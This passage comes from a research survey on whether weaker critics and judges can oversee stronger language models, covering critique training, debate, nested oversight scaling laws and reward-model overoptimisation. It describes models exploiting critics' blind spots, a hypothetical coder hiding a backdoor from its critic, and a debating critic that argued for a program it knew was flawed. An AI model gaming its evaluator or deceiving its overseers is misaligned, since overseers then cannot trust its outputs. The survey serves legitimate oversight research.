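Telling a model that its answer is wrong can also do harm. *CriticGEC* (2026) tested critics on Chinese grammar correction. The message "Incorrect; please try again" made the generator find slightly more errors but also make many more needless corrections. An untrained 8B critic made the results worse than using no critic, while a critic trained for the task raised the main score from 19.0 to 46.4.

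### Training with known answers

Jin and colleagues also used a weak critic's comments to train the larger model, so that it would improve without a critic at test time. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. The large model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The small model criticises each answer.
3. The large model revises each answer using the critique.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check rates the critique as relevant and useful.
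5. They run the large model over its original answer twice, with and without the critique in its prompt, and compare the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.
6. They train the model so that its probabilities without the critique move closer to those with it.

If *x* is the question, *y* the original answer and *c* the critique, the training reduces this sum over the positions *t* in the answer, averaged over the examples kept:

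Σₜ KL( *P*(next token | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ *P*(next token | *x*, *c*, *y* before *t*) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The critique-informed probabilities stay fixed during each update, so the model learns to answer as if it had read the critique.

Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%. In a separate experiment, a 1.7B critic helped train a 4B model on GPQA questions. The 4B model's average score on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a best of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The researchers picked these best scores from repeated tests on the same questions, which makes the gains look larger than they would on new questions.

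The fourth step weakens the claim that a weak supervisor could use this method, because the supervisor must already know which answers are correct to keep only the critiques that lead to them. It may not know this for the hardest tasks, where oversight matters most. The filter can also keep a critique that contributed nothing, because the original answer may already have been correct. Jin and colleagues report no comparison in which the large model learned from the same correct answers without a critic, so it is unclear how much the weak critic added.

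Wu and Raghunathan also relied on known solutions, but used them to train the critic. A model that can't find the flaw in an answer may find it when it can compare the answer with a correct solution. So they had the model write a verdict and feedback with the solution in view, then trained the same model to produce similar output without it. They also rewarded correct verdicts. At test time, the generator kept revising until the critic accepted its answer or 20 rounds had passed.

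The researchers used this method to train 1.7B, 4B and 8B critics for an 8B generator, on maths problems that the generator solved less than 20% of the time. Before training, the two smaller critics did no better than the 8B model checking its own work. After training, the 4B critic raised final accuracy to 26.4%, higher than the 20.6% with an untrained 8B critic and almost as high as the 27.4% with a trained one. The trained 1.7B critic raised it to 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8B critic.

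The critic's explanations helped, not just its verdicts. In another test with an 8B critic, Wu and Raghunathan replaced its verdicts with the true ones. An untrained critic's feedback added 5.2 points on these problems compared with a bare statement that the solution "appears to be incorrect", and training the critic added another 3.2. True verdicts also prevent needless revision of correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller if the critic had to judge the solutions itself.

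This approach needs solutions only during training, so a supervisor could train a critic on solved problems and use it on unsolved ones. That makes it more plausible for oversight than a method that needs the answer to every new problem. But the test problems were about as hard for the generator as the training problems, so the study doesn't show whether the critic's skill carries over to much harder ones.

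Xie and colleagues showed that a trained critic can help a more capable model that it didn't train with. They trained a 32B critic on programs written by the same underlying model, then had it criticise GPT-4o's. On competitive programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision and 25.5% after five. Five revisions using the untrained critic's comments lowered it to 19.5%, because they broke more programs than they fixed. On two other coding tests, the trained critic's advantage over the untrained one was small or reversed.

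### Helping a revision is not the same as detecting errors

A critic can improve answers without identifying which ones are wrong. Suppose it attaches the comment "check the boundary cases" to every answer. The comment doesn't indicate whether a particular answer has an error, but a capable model that follows it when revising may fix several errors.

Xie and colleagues' training results show that a critic can get better at judging programs without its comments leading to better revisions overall. Their 32B generator solved 7.9% of the problems on its first attempt, and 8.4% after criticism from an untrained copy of itself. In the first of two training stages, the critic learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results. Its combined score for recognising working and faulty programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6, but the success rate after revision stayed at 8.4%. With the new critiques,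 the reviser fixed more faulty programs, but it also broke 38% of the programs that had worked, up from 23%.

In the second stage, the researchers rewarded the critic when the revised program passed its tests. The success rate after revision rose to 11.8%, and the reviser broke only 11% of working programs. The critic became much more useful for revision even though it barely improved at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, with a recognition score of 69.1.

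Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied what a critic learns when its reward depends on the revised answer. They used a 3B critic and a 3B generator on school maths problems. When they rewarded the critic for correct final answers, it learned to discourage changes, which protected correct answers but left most errors in place. When they gave most of the reward for fixing wrong answers, the critic encouraged more changes, and the generator was more likely to spoil correct answers. The first reward made the critic better at recognising correct answers but worse at recognising incorrect ones, and the second had the opposite effect.

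Their solution was to reward accurate verdicts first, and then successful revisions, while keeping part of the reward for verdicts. On harder maths problems, verdict accuracy reached 82.8%, compared with 69.3% under Xie and colleagues' training method. Accuracy after revision was 48.6%, compared with 46.1%. Better error detection seems to help revision, but here a 13.5-point improvement in verdicts came with only a 2.5-point improvement in answers.

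The difference matters when a developer reuses a critic for another purpose. *DeepCritic* (2025) used critics to remove answers they considered wrong, then chose a solution by a vote among the rest. With an untrained 7B critic, the result could be worse than voting without the filter. A capable reviser can ignore bad advice, but a filter acts on every verdict, including the mistaken ones. A small critic that improves a large model's answers may therefore still miss most of that model's errors. In Zhou's grid, critics missed errors more often as the generators got stronger.

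### Who decides what to change?

Jin et al. and Xie et al. both present their results as evidence for scalable oversight. The results show that a weaker model can give a stronger one useful advice. But the stronger model decides which advice to follow, and the experiments assume that it is trying to improve its answer.

Suppose a coding model has written a program with a backdoor in one function. A small critic comments that the program doesn't check its inputs properly and that the function looks suspicious. The coding model could add the input checks, leave the function alone and say it is harmless. The revised program would be better by most measures, but an attacker could still get in. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the 32B reviser did well partly because it could ignore the small critic's misleading comments, but that freedom would also let it ignore correct ones.

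Even when the generator is trying to help, the supervisor can't tell whether to trust an answer just because it has improved. If revision raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, 15 answers in 100 are still wrong, with nothing to show which ones. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had answer keys, automatic tests or models to score the results. A supervisor without a reliable way to score answers would see only the revised answer and perhaps the critique. If the critic ends the loop by accepting an answer, the supervisor also gets a verdict, but its reliability depends on how well the critic detects errors.

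A critic's objection constrains the generator only if someone else decides whether the objection is right and can reject the answer if it is.

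## Can a weaker judge use a stronger critic's objections?

A weaker judge, such as a person or a small trusted model, can read a strong model's critique of an answer and decide whether to accept the answer. The judge's job is easier than the critic's because confirming a flaw usually takes less skill than finding one. The most capable generator has no stronger critic, but a second copy of the same model can examine its answers.

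The judge still has to rely on a critic it can't fully check. The critic might object to a sound answer or approve a flawed one. The judge can guard against some false objections by requiring evidence it can test, such as an input on which a program fails. False approval is harder to guard against because it gives the judge no specific claim to test. If the critic is a copy of the generator, it may also overlook the same mistakes, and if the generator were trying to get bad work accepted, the copy might try too.

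### Advisers, critics and debaters

OpenAI's 2022 study of summaries found that people notice more flaws when they read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, extended the idea by training a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The models also caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people helped mainly by filtering out false objections.

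In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues used weaker models in place of human judges. They compared debate, in which two models argue for different answers and the judge picks one, with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant the right or wrong answer to defend. Judges also did better with debate than alone on reading tasks where only the debaters could see the passage. On maths, coding and logic problems, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Some of debate's apparent success may therefore come from giving the judge information it lacked rather than from helping it check an argument.

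A lone adviser, or consultant, can make a judge less accurate as it gets stronger. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges answered reading questions more accurately when debaters had been trained to win debates, but not when a lone consultant had been trained to persuade.

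### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues asked whether a critic still helps when the judge has access to all the information and no model has to defend an answer it judges wrong. The generator solved a problem, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct.

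The code problems were 976 programming-contest questions with hidden tests. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right. The researchers chose these tasks because a program can mark the answers, which let them check the judges' verdicts.

They scored verdicts by macro-F1. For one label, such as "correct", the F1 score is:

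F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision for a label is the share of the judge's verdicts with that label that are right. Recall is the acceptance rate for "correct" and the detection rate for "incorrect". Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, and a judge that approves everything scores poorly on it. If the generator is right 60.8% of the time, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8%, but its F1 scores are 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

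The baseline was a consultancy, in which the generator defended its own answer without a critic. Full debate, in which the generator and critic also exchanged speeches, beat this baseline by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and Gemini, and by 15.7 for Claude Opus. It made no significant difference for the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2) or gpt-oss (+1.4).

The table shows a simpler comparison, in which the judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's first message. The critics' scores are calculated from their published error rates.

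| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

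In the first three rows, the critic was much better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge's score rose to about the critic's level. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, so it could give the judge little help.

With the critique, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's detection rate rose by 35 percentage points, while its acceptance rate barely changed. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct answers. With the critique, its acceptance rate rose by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose by 8.5 points.

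Argument after the critic's first message added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. Giving the judge more to read also doesn't explain the benefit by itself. On the code problems, adding a second consultant that defended its own separate solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points.

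### Does the judge check the objection?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers than the judge is alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Models are usually better at checking answers than at producing them, but this advantage alone didn't make a critic helpful. Every critic had it, including the two that didn't help.

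The evidence for the second condition comes from samples of transcripts, which Claude Opus checked for whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing a program on an example. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done so in 91–100% of the correct verdicts they reached after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 82% after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate. For Qwen3-4B, it was 67% after a consultancy and 53% after a debate.

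Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was a worse classifier than the judge, so even a judge that checked the critic's objections carefully might not have benefited from them.

Other evidence suggests that the successful judges often just followed the critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026, rewritten in June), Elasky and colleagues report that the judges' recall was higher when the critic was right than when it was wrong: 0.88 versus 0.47 for Qwen3.5-35B, 0.90 versus 0.56 for gpt-oss-20B, and 0.78 versus 0.52 for Qwen3-4B. The critic probably makes more mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, the researchers think the judges were "likely just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite being told to verify the solution themselves.

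A simple formula shows why this matters. If a critic is right in a share *c* of cases, and the judge's accuracy is *r* in those cases and *w* in the others, then:

judge's accuracy = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*w*

A judge that copies the critic has *r* = 100% and *w* = 0, so it is exactly as accurate as the critic. If *r* is 95% and *w* is 45%, a judge whose critic is right 90% of the time is also right 90% of the time. If the critic were right only half the time, the judge's accuracy would drop to 70%. A critic trying to mislead the judge could do more damage, because it could choose where to be wrong. The most important figure for safety is therefore *w*, the judge's accuracy when the critic is wrong, and an average score can hide it.

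### A tree and a missing objection

Elasky and colleagues illustrate their findings with individual cases, but the full transcripts in the paper's appendix differ from the descriptions.

In their example of a success, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. (A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.) The sum is smallest when all the nodes except the root are attached directly to it. The root's subtree then has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has size 1, for a total of 2*n* − 1. The generator's program should have rejected any *s* below 2*n* − 1, but it rejected only values below *n*. For *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it answered "Yes" and printed a tree whose subtree sizes add up to 5.

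Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found the error and rejected the program. According to the paper, the critic pointed out the lower bound of 2*n* − 1.

According to the transcript, however, the critic's official position was that the program was correct. While preparing its first speech, the critic worked out the bound and found that the program would fail for *n* = 2 and *s* = 2. It then cited the instruction "Always represent your position as correct" and wrote a speech defending the program. The transcript includes this private reasoning as part of the speech. The generator's reply answers "boundary condition concerns" that appear only in the reasoning, so the judge probably saw the reasoning too. The judge marked both the program and the critic wrong.

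The critic found a real flaw but argued that there wasn't one. It did this because of how the researchers had set up the debate. Nothing suggested it had an aim of its own, but the effect on a judge could be the same as if it had. If the critic's reasoning had stayed private, the judge would have seen only a confident endorsement.

In the paper's ARC-AGI-2 example, too, the critic's reasoning was more useful than its verdict. The critic raised the possibility that the generator had wrongly copied the input into a corner of the output grid, but then dropped the objection and approved the answer. The judge checked the objection against the training examples and rejected the grid.

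### The wrong objection to a wrong program

In the example of a failure, the program had to find the smallest number of points to block on a grid so that no path leads from a point within distance *n* of the centre to a point farther away. Paths can only go up, down, left or right. The sample answers are 4, 8 and 16 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3. The program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied by four, which fits all three samples.

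The program in the transcript has a special case for *n* = 0, where it prints the correct answer, 1. The critic misread the program as simply printing 4 × *n* and objected that it was wrong at *n* = 0. The judge noticed the misreading, rejected the objection and accepted the program. Elasky and colleagues misreport this exchange, writing that the critic correctly identified an error and that the judge dismissed it by inventing the special case.

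The program was still wrong. For positive *n*, the correct answer is *n*√2 rounded down, then multiplied by four, so the program first fails at *n* = 4, where it prints 16 instead of 20. The judge tested a larger value, *n* = 10, where the correct answer is 56, but it took its "expected" answer of 64 from the generator's formula.

Here, the critic reached the right verdict for a false reason, so a judge that copied the verdict would have done better than one that checked the reason.

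These discrepancies don't affect the main scores, which come from hidden tests and answer grids. But they cast some doubt on the figures for how often judges checked claims, because those figures come from a single model's reading of the transcripts and no person had verified a sample.

### How much does the critic add?

The critique helped less when the judge was already good without it. In tests by Elasky and colleagues, it raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score from 0.66 to 0.85, a gain of about 0.19, while the 122B judge gained about 0.05, from 0.80 to 0.85. This is encouraging for oversight of the most capable models, for which there may be no stronger judge.

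The critic's contribution also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to be sceptical of the generator. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.75 on the answers alone, which cut the critic's contribution to 10 points. The sceptical prompt seems to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one case, the judge rejected a correct program for a bug that the previous line of code made impossible, although the generator and the critic had both described the code correctly.

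The June post adds three pairings on olympiad-style maths problems and reports that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight pairings overall. One of the two new successes, gpt-oss on maths, is doubtful. Debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, so debate won only because the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score. For the larger Qwen pair on maths, the critique raised the judge's score from 0.64 to 0.71, a smaller gain than on code.

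A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges that give "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts about equally often, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, which doesn't have this problem. On that measure, debate beat consultancy by 13–14 points in the three original successes, and the two differed by about one point in the two failures.

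The same commenter made a more serious objection, that this wasn't an adversarial debate. Under the instructions, the critic would win by judging the solution correctly, so it had no incentive to mislead. The experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from an honest and more capable assistant, but not whether the judge could cope with a critic trying to get a bad answer accepted.

Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, and the judge and critic always came from the same family, so they may share blind spots. All the tasks had answers that a program could mark, unlike the research plans and long projects for which people would most want this kind of help. Elasky and colleagues suggest that before using a critic on a new kind of task, a developer use a small set of answers whose correctness is known to test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right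 answers from wrong ones. They also suggest reading the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's objections.

### People who know that the model is usually right

Human judges may find it harder to stay neutral, because they know that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested this on difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told the 192 participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Participants gave their own estimates, then revised them after talking to the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which the researchers hoped would counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

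Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This can happen when wrong answers are a minority. If a model is right 75% of the time, a 2-point loss in accuracy on its right answers cancels out a 6-point gain on its wrong ones.

In a second study, two groups checked GPT-4's long answers by doing research online, one of them with GPT-4's advice on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Such research doesn't help much if people mainly look for evidence that supports the answers.

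Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model otherwise. This strategy improves results even if people can't judge the model's arguments, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

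An oversight method should be more accurate than always accepting the model's answer. The Qwen3.5-35B judge met this standard on code. It was right in about 88% of cases after a debate, while the generator's solutions were right about 74% of the time. As generators improve, accepting every answer becomes harder to beat, even though it still catches no errors.

### What happens as the gap widens?

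Elasky and colleagues tested pairs that were fairly close in ability, at least on code. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates what happens across larger gaps by having models play four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. Every overseer was paired with every opponent, so the results of each game form a grid like a size grid, but arranged by general capability instead of size.

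They converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If the overseer's score is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A player 400 points behind has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Each model received separate scores as an overseer and as an opponent. The researchers compared these with the model's general Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two responses is better. They assumed that skill at a game depends on general capability *g* in three stages:

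- Below a threshold *g*₁, skill stays at a minimum, because the model can't really play.
- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises in a straight line.
- Above *g*₂, skill stays at a maximum, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

Noughts and crosses shows the last stage. Two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise.

In the debate game, the researchers assigned two debaters opposing answers to a question and had them argue for three rounds. A judge, acting as the overseer, read the transcript and picked a side. The main test used TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. More capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were no better at getting the judge to pick the wrong one, probably because a stronger debater argues better for the true answer as well as for the false one. The pattern was similar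 on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, more capable judges did little better than weaker ones.

This result is more hopeful than one in which opponents improve faster than overseers. But it depends on one debater always arguing for the truth. If two copies of a model cooperated to deceive the judge, the game would no longer work, and Engels and colleagues leave that possibility out.

### Chains of overseers

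If the gap is too wide for one step, a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then oversee a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Shorter steps are easier, but there are more of them to go wrong. Suppose that the total gap is *D* points, that a chain divides it into *n* equal steps, and that the overseer has an advantage of *A* points against an opponent of the same general capability. If skill rises point for point with general capability in both roles, then:

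chance of success = [1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*)

The table applies this formula to a gap of 400 points, with invented values for the advantage.

| Overseer's advantage at equal capability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% |

A chain of oversight steps helps only if the game gives the overseer an advantage. Otherwise, each extra step adds another chance to fail. Even with an advantage, too many steps make oversight worse.

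Engels and colleagues used the scores from their games to estimate the best achievable success rate for a total gap of 400 points. It was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involved finding a hidden traitor, spotting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a role-played escape. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

A debate judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so a rate of 51.7% is close to having no useful oversight. Guessing is also why the estimate for debate levels off near 50%. The figures for the other games are much lower, but random play almost never wins those games.

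These percentages are not forecasts of whether people will be able to control advanced AI. The calculation extends the straight-line trends and leaves out the upper plateau, where a more capable model would be no better as an overseer. It also treats the steps as independent, but the same error could pass every model in a chain if they all share a blind spot. Chatbot Arena scores also reflect which responses people like. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

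The hardest assumption to defend is that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won a game against it. A judge's correct answer to a question about a common misconception shows very little about whether the debaters would oversee the next model honestly. The researchers also used ordinary models prompted to act as opponents. Engels and colleagues note that models trained to act against their overseers would be a more realistic test.

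## What happens when a generator is trained against a smaller critic?

In the experiments so far, the critic's mistakes had no influence on what the generator wrote. That can change when a developer trains the generator by rewarding answers the critic approves, because the generator then adapts to the critic, including its mistakes. Jin and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only critiques that led to answers they knew to be correct. A developer without an answer key has to rely on the critic's approval.

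### How training finds a critic's mistakes

In one common method, the generator writes several answers to the same problem, the critic scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Correct answers usually score well, so the generator improves. But a wrong answer that the critic accepts gets the same reward. According to *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), training can reinforce a flaw only if the generator produces it and the critic rewards it. Flaws that the critic would miss therefore do no harm if the generator never produces them, but even a rare one can become more common once the critic rewards it.

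A simple model shows how. Suppose 60% of a generator's answers are correct, 38% are wrong in ordinary ways and 2% are wrong but very convincing. The critic accepts 80% of the correct answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 98% of the convincing wrong ones. In each round of training, the share of each kind is multiplied by its acceptance rate, and the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. (All the numbers are invented.)

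| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Convincing wrong | Accepted by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 58% |
| 3 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 84% |
| 20 | 34% | 0% | 66% | 92% |

Accuracy peaks in the third round, after training has removed nearly all the ordinary mistakes. From then on, convincing wrong answers slowly replace correct ones because the critic accepts the wrong ones slightly more often. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who sees only the critic's verdicts has no sign that accuracy is falling.

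If the critic accepted every correct answer, convincing wrong answers could not overtake correct ones in this model. But if the generator never solves a problem, training on that problem can only favour the most convincing wrong answer.

### A scaling law from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their critics were reward models, which give each answer a single score and are usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Collecting enough human judgements to track the damage would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model's choices to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator with 1.2 billion parameters for a proxy's score and tracked the gold model's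 score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new generators. The gain in gold score, *R*, followed one of two formulas:

- **Picking the best of many answers:** *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- **Reinforcement learning:** *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

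In both formulas, *α* reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and *β* reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. The second formula peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1), and the gain there is *βd*.

In reinforcement learning, *α* was nearly the same for every proxy, while *β* fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. If *α* is 1, lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from *d* = 2.7 to *d* = 4.5 and raises the gain there from about 1.4 to 1.8. A larger critic therefore allows more training and a better result, but the gold score still eventually falls as long as *β* is above zero. The formula for picking the best answer also has a peak, which fits the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 candidates.

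Under fairly mild assumptions, random noise in the proxy's scores would slow the improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because training produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

They also replaced the 1.2B generator with a 6B one, expecting the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. The 6B model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the 1.2B model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This held even for a proxy with 12 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the generator.

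That is encouraging for small critics, but the study used only two generator sizes and a "gold" standard that was itself a model. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a critic deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for models that were.

### Does a larger critic prevent the decline?

Most later evidence agrees with the formula, in that a larger critic delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 critics of 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. The critics then supplied the rewards for three generators of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. Among critics that scored answers without reasoning first, larger ones generally led to a higher peak and a later decline.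 But by the end of training, every generator had high scores from its own critic and poor ones from the gold standard. A penalty for moving too far from the original generator didn't prevent this.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran a small grid of experiments on the GSM8K school maths problems. The critics were ordinary chat models that read a solution and answered yes or no, without seeing an answer key or writing out any reasoning. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 critics on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

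| Generator | Critic | Answers the critic accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The 7B critic prevented the fall in accuracy but didn't produce a gain. This wasn't just because the training was too short. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B generator for answers that matched the key, its accuracy rose by about 5 points. (The 0.5B generator didn't clearly improve even then, so its flat result says less about the critic.)

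The 7B critic also became less reliable during training. At a pass mark that initially accepted 80% of correct answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 16–22% to about half by the end. In one solution it accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

Across model families, a critic's size was a poor guide to how much of its remaining ability to reject wrong answers it lost during the generator's training. With the 0.5B generator, Wang measured a loss of 37% for the 7B Qwen critic, 67% for an 8B Llama critic and 85% for a 7B OLMo critic.

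Only one of Wang's critics, a 0.6B model paired with the 1.5B generator, was smaller than its generator. It ended up accepting 99% of wrong answers, and the generator's accuracy fell from 61% to 46.5%. But a critic as large as the generator did just as badly. The 0.6B model could also solve about as many of the problems as the generator, so the pairing doesn't really test a weaker critic.

Over a training run of ordinary length, a better critic can do more than delay the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B generator to answer medical and science questions. Either a weak critic (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) checked each answer against a list of requirements, and three frontier models later checked the critic's decisions.

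The researchers measured how often all three frontier models disagreed with the critic when it newly marked a requirement as met. Under the weak critic, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong critic, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Even the strong critic could enforce only what was on the list. Judges working without the list preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

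A critic's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections affect training differently. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), a 4B generator learned from deliberately weakened checkers while an exact program scored every answer. The damage came from checkers that accepted too many answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that wrong rejections can teach a generator to withhold correct answers it is able to produce.

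### Can a smaller critic still teach?

A generator may learn something useful from a smaller critic before the decline begins. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 generators of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, and critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose between pairs of those stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard.

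A 4B generator generally wrote better stories when trained against a larger critic, and the gains continued when the critic was larger than the generator. But the highest-rated stories came from an 8B generator with a 4B critic. That pair's best five checkpoints averaged 1645 Elo points, slightly ahead of 1630 for a 4B generator with a 14B critic. As in the experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, the score also reflects the generator's own ability.

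The ratings also don't show that people would like the stories. When the generator and critic both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the top-rated checkpoint's stories began with the same line.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) varied only the critic used to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, the generator. They turned the perplexity signal described earlier into a reward, which was higher when the critic assigned the generator's text a higher probability. Two other models compared the trained generator's answers with its answers from before training.

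The trained generator won 70% of the comparisons with the largest critic, which had about 4 billion parameters, and about 59% with the smallest, which had 270 million. Only the smallest critic was smaller than the generator. Much of that critic's apparent benefit may not have come from its judgements, because a generator trained against a critic with random weights won 55.8%.

This reward also draws the generator towards what the critic would have written. That helps if the critic is the better writer, but it could hold back a more capable generator. The researchers didn't test a generator more capable than its critic, or training long enough for the generator to drift into the critic's habits.

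The evidence is less clear on whether larger generators exploit a critic sooner. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with 14B and 32B generators and found almost the same rise in wrongly credited requirements as with the 7B one, which agrees with the 2022 result. In the story experiment, however, larger generators' gold ratings peaked earlier when they were trained against a 4B critic that reasoned before choosing. The 8B generator's rating peaked around step 130, the 4B generator's around step 320, and the smaller generators' near the end of the run, at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger generators may find a critic's weaknesses sooner, but they didn't test that explanation.

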